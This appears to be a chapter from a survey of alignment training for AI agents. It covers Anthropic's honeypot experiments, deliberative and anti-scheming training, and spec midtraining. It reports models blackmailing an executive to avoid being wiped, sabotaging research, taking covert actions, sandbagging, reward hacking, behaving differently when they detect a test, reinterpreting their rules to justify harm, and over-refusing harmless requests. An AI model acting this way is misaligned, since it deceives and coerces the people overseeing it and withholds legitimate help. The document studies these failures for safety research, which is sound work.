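Most of the agents described so far learned from examples of good behavior or from rewards for it, which need not explain why the behavior is good. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared such examples with training data that gives reasons. It found that 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved Claude Sonnet 4's behavior as an agent about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

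### A test of harmful initiative

Anthropic tests the model with honeypot evaluations, which are simulated situations that offer it a tempting harmful action. They measure agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes a harmful action on its own initiative to advance its goals. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes scenarios in which the agent can blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research, or frame a user for serious crimes.

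In one blackmail scenario, the agent handles email for a fictional organization and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the leaders' approval, and that he is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

This differs from both an accident and a harmful request, because the agent understands what it is doing and nobody has asked it to do harm. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. According to the system card, earlier Claude models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then decided that their goals justified it. Many of the models Tang and colleagues tested also recognized the harm and acted anyway.

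### Why chat training left a gap

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training accidentally encouraged this behavior, training for other skills had bad side effects, or the safety training left a gap. They favor the third because nearly all of the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. They argue that in agentic situations, the model reverted to expectations about AI behavior learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites similar evidence that models tend to revert to behavior learned before fine-tuning.

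Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, although even then the rate was quite high. The name doesn't affect how much harm the sabotage would do, so part of the model's restraint depended on a surface cue. Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, and the misalignment rate fell only slightly before leveling off.

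The evidence against side effects from other training is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during RL, but that experiment used only RL environments that target harmlessness, so it could not show how training on coding or other skills affects alignment. Hahm and colleagues found that training a model on harmless web tasks made it carry out harmful ones more often, so such side effects are possible.

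### Declining with and without an explanation

The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very similar to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. This training had little effect.

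The researchers next changed how they generated the responses. The most effective method was to instruct the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training on the responses. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the harmful option.

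| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | — | 22% |
| Assistant declines a honeypot | About 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

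The rates are averages over the three kinds of scenario. When the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, they got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the differences. They also turned off extended thinking in all of this data, so the reasoning is an explanation addressed to the user rather than the model's private deliberation.

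Training on situations so close to the test can improve the score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained only two released models on these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

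In the advice dataset, the user has the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant discusses what to do. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader assessment, in which an AI auditor looks for many kinds of misaligned behavior.

One example, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, is closer to everyday agentic caution than the blackmail test. A security architect for a power grid must get human approval for any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. The rule followed an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the approval delay. The architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number. Instead, it applies the consequence rule and explains why it makes sense, suggesting that the architect automate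 defenses that are easy to reverse and have little impact, while keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

The pipeline for producing these conversations has six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message and any background instructions.
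4. Have Claude review and improve that draft.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response.

Skipping the fourth step raised the misalignment rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the sixth step, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, close to the 22% for the model without this training. The final rewrite therefore accounted for most of the benefit, even though the unrevised responses already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

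The advice data is closer to the test than its format suggests. The process of generating it started with a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests. Claude then looked for relevant principles in the constitution. The conversations and the honeypots share a central temptation, to reach a reasonable goal by improper means. The model applied a lesson about that temptation, learned from chats about other people's choices, to its own choices with tools.

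This result also complicates Anthropic's diagnosis. The advice consists of chats, just like the older safety data, so a lack of tool use can't by itself explain why the older data failed. The subject of the conversations and the quality of the responses must matter too.

### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to teach the constitution more directly through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble its original training text. Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents of each subtype, revised them, and scored them for consistency with the constitution.

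To test the effect of format, the researchers turned the same material into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas the chats may also teach the model that the assistant invents answers on this subject.

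Kutasov and colleagues also added about 12,000 fictional stories, roughly 30 million tokens. Stories can describe characters' thoughts, so they can show the reasons for the characters' actions. In these stories, an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories contain nothing more dramatic. Adding them reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes matter, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

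Training on a large set of documents that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result covers only blackmail and started from a model with a much higher rate, so it is not comparable with the 1% from the advice data. Adding more text continued to help up to at least 350 million tokens.

Models that recalled the constitution better blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had absorbed some of it rather than just memorized it. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and reduced blackmail independently. The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that a model can learn what Claude should value without fully applying it to itself.

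### Whether the effect lasts

To test whether these gains survive later training, the researchers trained four versions of a small Claude model further, using RL aimed at harmlessness. One version had only ordinary fine-tuning beforehand, and the others had also trained on constitution documents. The versions that behaved better before RL continued to do so throughout it.

Other kinds of later training may weaken the effect more. OpenAI researchers trained models on a similar amount of text, about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks without any safety training. The documents gave no clear benefit on agentic tests, even though they explained why the AI did not act otherwise, so including reasons in the training text was not enough. However, the documents were fictional cases rather than discussions of a constitution, and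 OpenAI's model went through a different kind of RL.

The aligned documents produced clearly better results than the misaligned ones on only one of OpenAI's chat tests, a variant of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. OpenAI's agentic tests, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating at coding, are also quite different from Anthropic's honeypots, so the two companies' results conflict less than they first appear to.

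Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo alignment training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that harmless extra training erased as much as 88% of the improvement in an open model that had learned from aligned responses alone, and at most 39% in a version that had first trained on documents. Each figure comes from a single run, but both support Anthropic's view that documents help the effect last.

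### Tools that the agent never uses

Anthropic's older RL environments for harmlessness mostly contained a harmful request and little else. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and longer, more varied background instructions to some of them, and left the user's messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, but the results section describes a small but statistically significant increase in the speed of improvement.

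If safety training never includes tools, a model can learn to refuse harmful requests only in plain chats, much as the calendar agent can learn to ask only before calling `delete_event`. Adding tool definitions to the training makes this less likely, even if the model never uses the tools. But it doesn't teach the model what tools do, because the model never has to read a description to decide how careful to be. The researchers changed the tools and the background instructions together, so the separate effect of the tools is unknown.

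### Reasons or better responses

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating the desired behavior is not enough and that a model must learn why it makes sense. However, their main comparison changed more than the reasons, since the published examples also differ in what the assistant decides to do. In the example without the added instruction, an assistant that assesses ship damage refuses to sabotage a rival and gives the brief reason that doing so would compromise its integrity. In the example with the instruction, the assistant discusses its obligations at length, then decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

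The advice data has the same problem. A final rewrite can improve a response's practical suggestions, tone and honesty about uncertainty as well as its reasons. The ablation shows that the rewrite matters, but it doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

A model can also pick up a disposition from text that contains no explanations. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* describes training Llama 3.3 70B on records of tool calls without written reasoning, some of which included harmful acts such as stopping another agent's process. The trained model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a simulated scenario. Removing every harmful act from the records only lowered the rate to 24.6%, whereas training on records that were harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5%. The instructions used to generate the records had evidently affected the rest of the records too, not only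 the harmful acts. Anthropic's added instruction could have influenced its model in a similar way.

De la Fuente and Conmy tried to isolate the effect of a stated reason with a much simpler behavior. They trained Qwen3-4B on math answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But using a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes instead raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. The sentence about boxes also states a rule without giving a reason for it.

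De la Fuente and Conmy's second experiment is closer to Anthropic's. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that gave weight to animal suffering. For comparison, they trained another version on the same practical recommendations, but with ordinary practical reasons in place of concern for animals. That version expressed less concern for animals in new situations. Since the recommendations stayed the same, this is better evidence that the content of the reasons matters. In a similar experiment, explicit reasons also strengthened a model's trained tendency to argue against being shut down. Explanations can therefore help both good and bad dispositions generalize.

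Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) provide a different control in *Constitutional adapters*. They adapted Anthropic's advice and story recipe to open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also used nearly the same pipeline to produce a second set of texts from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. Training on the constitution texts made Qwen3.5-4B more resistant to several attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, while training on the handbook texts made it less resistant. The values in the texts therefore mattered, since well-written text from nearly the same pipeline was not enough. Both sets contained demonstrations as well as explanations, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

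In simulated agent tasks, the constitution training almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. However, the main version, which subtracts the effect of the handbook training, refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often, and scores for coding and tool use fell. Lowet is in Anthropic's fellowship program, so this is only partly an outside replication. Anthropic also reports that open models taught a written specification showed less agentic misalignment.

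Teaching reasons may not be the only way to achieve broad transfer. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in RL with similar effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior beyond the training domains. The evidence for training on rich, varied material about values is stronger than the evidence that explanations are essential.

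### From blackmail to accidents

Anthropic's honeypots test whether an agent avoids a harm it can easily recognize, but not whether it can recognize a harm that follows from an unfamiliar tool. An agent doesn't need to read a tool description closely to see that a blackmail email is harmful, because it already knows what sending an email does and the harm lies in the message. With the shop's `merge_accounts` tool, the agent has to infer the danger from the description.

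The advice data might still help with accidents. The power grid conversation links human approval to reversibility, and a model that learned this link could apply it to orders and refunds. Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model on the same calendar conversations, in which the agent asks before deleting a meeting. The first copy's data would include only the agent's question, the second's would add the explanation that nobody can restore the meeting, and the third's would instead add an equally long explanation about something else. If reasons help, the second copy should ask most reliably before calling `place_order`, without asking more often than the others before calling `delete_cart_item`.

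Such a test would also have to measure needless questions, which the honeypot rates don't count. The published example of a model after advice training is somewhat encouraging. The model considers blackmail, gossip and an appeal to management, then accepts the shutdown because the organization's leaders have approved it. But one response is little evidence of how often the model interrupts ordinary work.

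Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods don't replace well-designed RL and would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. A model that has learned the reasons for asking may therefore still lose the habit if later RL rewards only completed orders. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at other scales.

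### What a perfect score covers

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that it never engages in blackmail. However, Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios modeled on the test. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the Haiku 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for an expanded version of the test because the model often said it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to reflect how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

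Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the same difficulty. It took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs, but Anthropic found that it considered the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models did. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test made misaligned behavior more common in some cases. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested even more often, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

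The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are less exposed to this problem, because Anthropic finished pretraining the model before publishing the scenarios. Later models may have read about them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran two of the published scenarios 48 times in total, with small or medium-sized models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and none took the harmful action. Models without Anthropic's training can therefore now also have near-zero rates of harmful action on these scenarios, and the paper calls for harder, less public tests. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in new simulations, including in Claude models released after Anthropic adopted these methods.

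## Experiments on open models taught a written specification

In Anthropic's comparison of explanations with demonstrations, the responses that included reasons often recommended better actions too, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reasons from that of actions by giving two open models different reasons and then identical demonstrations. The models learned different general values. This work builds on OpenAI's earlier practice of training models on the text of a specification.

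### Training on the rules themselves

Developers had long used written safety rules to label or grade answers, then trained models on the results. The model never read the rules and had to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that puts the rules into the training data. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

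1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers to a set of requests, and keep the good ones.
3. Remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the rest. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them without a prompt.
4. Continue with RL, using a reward model that has access to the specification.

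OpenAI reported that this generalized well to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but the results it highlighted for its o1 model came from chat requests. A year later, it tested agents with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini on a short specification against covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

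The training used a narrow set of environments in which the model could gain by secretly breaking rules. The tests used more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently. These tests covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating on rewards, in settings from software engineering to corporate offices.

| Share of test runs | o3, before → after | o4-mini, before → after |
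|---|---|---|
| Model takes a covert action | 13% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Model's reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) shows that o3 takes fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentions that it is being tested, so growing awareness of tests may explain part of the improvement. After training, o3 mentioned being tested only about 2 percentage points more often, which is too little to explain a fall of more than 12 points in covert actions, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. On conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception proportionally much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI does not fully understand why, and the rates of covert actions and deception are not directly comparable.

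The training held up fairly well when o4-mini went through further training in skills such as coding. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. In rare cases, the trained models cited the specification but acted covertly anyway, or made up principles that were not in the specification.

Under the specification, the model should treat any unclear case as a violation, which is a version of Millidge's default. It should also refuse and alert someone when it can't comply. These are cautious habits, but the tests measured only whether an agent knowingly hid something, so an agent that cancels the wrong order and reports it truthfully would get a perfect score. The figures also compare each model with itself before training, so they can't separate the effect of the specification from that of practice in the training environments.

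### The cheese experiment

Deliberative alignment teaches the specification during fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues teach it earlier, in a stage they call model spec midtraining. Between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification, such as memos, blog posts and case studies. The researchers suspected that demonstrations fail to generalize because they fit more than one lesson, as the calendar conversations fit the tool rule, the word rule and the consequence rule. If the model has already learned the intended reason, fine-tuning might teach it the lesson that matches.

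The researchers tested this with preferences about cheese. In every demonstration chat, the assistant preferred certain cheeses, for example cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no general value at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

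The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Neither subject appeared in the cheese chats, so the documents must have determined how each model generalized.

To check whether the documents alone had taught the values, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese chats. Those copies showed the values less strongly in new domains, so the chats had strengthened values they never mentioned. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the study, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the values, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

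This suggests that the calendar agent's developer could keep the existing conversations and add documents explaining that the agent asks because nobody can restore a deleted meeting. But caution is harder to extend than a preference about cheese. A model can usually tell which of two products is cheaper, but it has to work out from a description whether an unfamiliar tool does something permanent.

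### From chat demonstrations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried the method on the honeypot evaluation from Anthropic's experiments, in which an email agent faces replacement. Their specification on self-preservation explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple chats with one question and one answer.

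The table gives the average rate of harmful actions. The middle row is a baseline modeled on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning cut misbehavior by less than a third, while adding the documents cut it by more than nine tenths. On the newer Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning alone cut it by about three quarters. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning worked better than demonstrations with reasoning alone. This could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning and don't want to shape that reasoning directly.

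The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar rate of misbehavior if it had first been trained on the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth as many with it. These reductions don't count the documents, which came to 41 million tokens. Needing fewer demonstrations matters most when good ones are scarce, as they are for tools that don't exist yet.

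When trained on the largest set of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B almost never misbehaved, whether or not it had also been trained on the documents. The test therefore could not show whether the documents added anything. They may make no difference to a developer who has plenty of demonstrations with reasoning, or they may still help in harder situations.

In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers says the models in the honeypot tests had already been through ordinary chat training when they were trained on the documents. In the cheese experiment, the documents came before any chat training, as the researchers intend the method to work. A commenter prefers this order because a model that already has an identity might take the documents as a description of how it should appear.

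The result is good evidence that what a model learns from chat can carry over to its behavior as an agent with tools. But the specification covered the same temptation as the test, so the test put a familiar danger in a new setting.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanations meant to cultivate judgment. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specifications with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They also matched the amount of training data.

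Both additions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder describes a model that justified harm by calling its own deletion an irreversible action of the kind a rule was supposed to prevent. The model recognized that the deletion was permanent but overlooked whose decision it was. The consequence rule could be misused in the same way. If a customer asks the shop agent to close her account, the agent should make sure she understands that this is permanent and then close it. An agent that has learned only to prevent permanent changes might obstruct her, but it would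 have no reason to if it had learned to ask because the customer should decide about such losses.

All three specifications contained the same rules, so this experiment does not show that reasons can replace rules. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance also worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. Subrules helped too, perhaps because they left less room for interpretation. A subrule for tools might state that charging a card counts as irreversible even when the tool only adds an order. That would help a model with `place_order` whether or not the model understood why.

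Explicit rules also have advantages that a misalignment rate does not measure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that combines background values with "explicit, legible rules" and gives the public something definite to examine and criticize. A developer can revise a single rule when it causes problems. A program can also check whether an agent followed the rule, as the replay verifier in EffectWorld did for confirmations, but it could not check whether an agent used good judgment. Explicit rules also suit a user who relies on an agent to ask before every payment, since an agent that understands the reason for asking and usually does so would not be reliable enough.

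A later experiment found almost no benefit from giving reasons for the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second gave the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to American interests. The three models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty, both before and after RL that rewarded breaking the rules. Arguments that a rule did not apply also appeared about equally often in their outputs.

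There was only one training run per constitution, and national interest is a strained reason for being honest or avoiding harm, whereas Li and colleagues' reasons explained what each rule was for. The two results are compatible if a reason helps only when it shows where the rule should apply. A reason based on national interest does not show this, but "Nobody can restore a deleted meeting" shows when to ask for confirmation, because it distinguishes `place_order` from `delete_cart_item`.

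### Conflicting examples and undemonstrated rules

Li and colleagues' demonstrations all agreed with the specification, but a developer's data usually contains some that don't. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined this with models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. The right crew could be defined as the one chosen under a charter of fairness rules that ignores price, or as the cheapest one. In the demonstrations, the same crew was right by both standards.

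When the standards disagreed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it was trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it was trained on documents about profit. This confirms the cheese result with a larger model and a task that requires decisions. When the researchers replaced 2% of the demonstrations with examples that contradicted the documents, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

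The first model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed any difference. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between models' knowledge of risk and their actions. In this experiment, a small change in the training data was enough to produce one.

These results suggest that documents alone would not have preserved the habit of asking for confirmation in EffectWorld. Most of its training examples were public conversations. If even a few percent of the tool calls in those conversations were irreversible and made without asking, they might outweigh a large set of documents explaining why to ask. Baines and colleagues mostly used one training run per condition and a simple task, so the 2% figure may not hold elsewhere.

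They also tested rules that appeared in the documents but in none of the demonstrations, which is the situation an agent faces with a new tool. The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading the documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained worked examples of these two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions.

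In another setting, models read about an invented version of Python and then saw demonstrations of half its unusual rules. At every model size, they used the other rules less as this training went on. Something similar may have happened in EffectWorld, where practice with some confirmations left the model less likely to ask before a purchase. A developer who demonstrates confirmation for only a few tools can't assume that the model will stay as cautious with others.

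The effect was also weaker when RL replaced demonstrations. In a third model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when followed by ordinary demonstrations, but by only 8% when followed by RL on the same assignments without written reasoning. When RL included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

Training unrelated to the specification can also erase what the documents taught. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the advantage from documents about a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. OpenAI found that stories about aligned AIs had no clear effect on agents after reasoning training, and its models were given no matching demonstrations. In the honeypot tests, documents alone had a far smaller effect than documents combined with demonstrations.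 Together, these results suggest that documents need matching demonstrations to have a lasting effect.

### Safety reasoning tested only in chat

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better durability without using a specification. For each of about 185,000 harmless and harmful requests, the model being trained writes a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best response. It then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes poor examples, and the rest become training data for the stage before fine-tuning.

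This lowered the rate at which Qwen3-4B complied with malicious requests from 34.1% to 6.6%. The rate stayed low in later training, at 5.5% after fine-tuning on an equal mix of safety and general data and 7.6% after fine-tuning on general data alone. It was also lower when the same reasoning examples were used in midtraining (7.5%) than in ordinary fine-tuning (22.8%).

The format resembles consequence reasoning, and the model applied it to math problems as well as dangerous requests. When the researchers removed the part about consequences, scores on ordinary tasks fell by more than ten points. Training on harmful requests alone reduced compliance with them to zero, but the model then refused many harmless ones.

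These experiments did not test agents. All nine safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests and attempts to trick a chat model into answering them, and the benchmarks for ordinary ability cover subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The documents describe the consequences of answering a question, not of calling a tool.

### Learning to ask every time

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies methods like those of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. To teach the model appropriate initiative, the researchers created examples in which it asked for clarification when a request left something out. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

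They explain this as a failure to show when the behavior should not occur. If nearly every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can fit the data just as well by always doing Y. Calendar data that contained only deletions would have the same flaw. The Google DeepMind team now has a language model search each dataset for patterns that appear too often, which people tend to miss when they review examples one at a time.

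The chat demonstrations improved results on all the safety tests, including two with agents, and the documents helped on most of them. The documents were hard to get right. Models could name the intended traits well before they showed them in conversation, and early versions lost general ability. Because the synthetic chats contained no tool calls, some models became worse at using tools. A model that can't call a tool may invent a reason for not calling it, which can be wrongly scored as a refusal on a safety test.

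### Principles against demonstrations with unfamiliar tools

None of these studies uses matched data to test whether training on principles or on demonstrations better prevents accidental harm with tools absent from training. The honeypots and covert-action tests concern harm that the agent recognizes, the cheese and trading-voyage experiments involve no danger, and *Safety Mid-Training* involves no tools.

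The cheese experiment could be adapted to fill this gap. Suppose the calendar conversations all show an agent asking before it deletes a shared meeting and acting directly when it reads events. One set of documents could explain that the agent asks because nobody can restore a deleted meeting, and another that it asks because the meeting affects other people. After identical demonstrations, both models would get two new tools:

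| New tool | Reason taught: permanent loss | Reason taught: effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| `place_order`, which charges the user's own card | Ask | Proceed |
| `rename_shared_list`, which anyone can reverse | Proceed | Ask |

If the models behaved as the table predicts, their caution on unfamiliar tools would have come from the reasons they were taught. If both asked before every action, they would have learned to ask indiscriminately, like the model that asked for clarification about simple arithmetic. Training a third model on enough extra calendar demonstrations to match the length of the documents would show whether more examples could have the same effect. Repeating the test after adding a small share of training conversations in which the agent makes irreversible calls without asking would show whether the effect persists with the kind of data developers actually use.

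## The same action through chat, code, an API or a screen

Kovalenko and Redchych replaced every tool when they moved their agent from the office to the shop, but the agent still called each tool by name and could read its description. In other software, an agent has to type a command or click on a screen to get the same effect. An agent that learned caution through one of these interfaces may not show it in another.

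### One deletion in four forms

Suppose a shop employee wants to remove customer 4127, and the shop's database deletes a customer's orders along with the customer.

| Interface | What the model writes | Where it can learn that the orders will disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Open the customer's page and choose Delete." | General knowledge, or what the employee says |
| Shell command | `psql shop -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4127"` | The table definitions, if it looks them up |
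| API (structured call) | `delete_customer(id=4127)` | The tool description, if its author mentioned it |
| Screen | `click(912, 640)` | The screenshot, or a warning that appears later |

In chat, the employee still has to carry out the advice, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake. The shell command contains an alarming word, but how much it deletes depends on the `WHERE` clause at the end. Without that clause, it would try to delete every customer. The same deletion could be inside a script that the agent starts with `python tidy.py`, a command that contains no alarming word.

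An agent working through a screen can use the same kind of click to open a menu or delete a customer's record. The action aₜ contains only the click's coordinates, so its meaning depends on the latest screenshot, oₜ₋₁. If the list has reloaded since then, the click may delete the record in the next row. Deleting a record may also require searching, selecting a row, clicking a trash icon and confirming the deletion in a warning box, and only the last of these steps is permanent. The warning may be clearer than any tool description, but the agent can dismiss it with one more click.

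*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off between APIs, which make an action's meaning clear by naming the operation and its exact arguments, and screens, which give access to almost any software. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can restrict an API agent's access to individual operations, whereas an agent using a graphical user interface (GUI) has broad access to whatever the screen offers. The model's own caution therefore matters most on screens, where the consequences of an action can be hardest to tell.

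### Refusing in words and making the call

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. A program marks a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asks for protected data or leaves out a required approval.

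The table shows results without the added pressure. The last column is calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal carries over to some extent, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat, but for Qwen3-14B the difference is only about ten points. The added pressure raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 52% to 66%, and changed the other models' rates by six points or less.

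The versions with tools also name the tools to use, so the wording changes along with the access. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, avoided this problem in half of their prompts by stating a goal without naming a tool. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for restricted data and actions in six regulated fields, and analyzed 17,420 runs. Naming the tools made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2.

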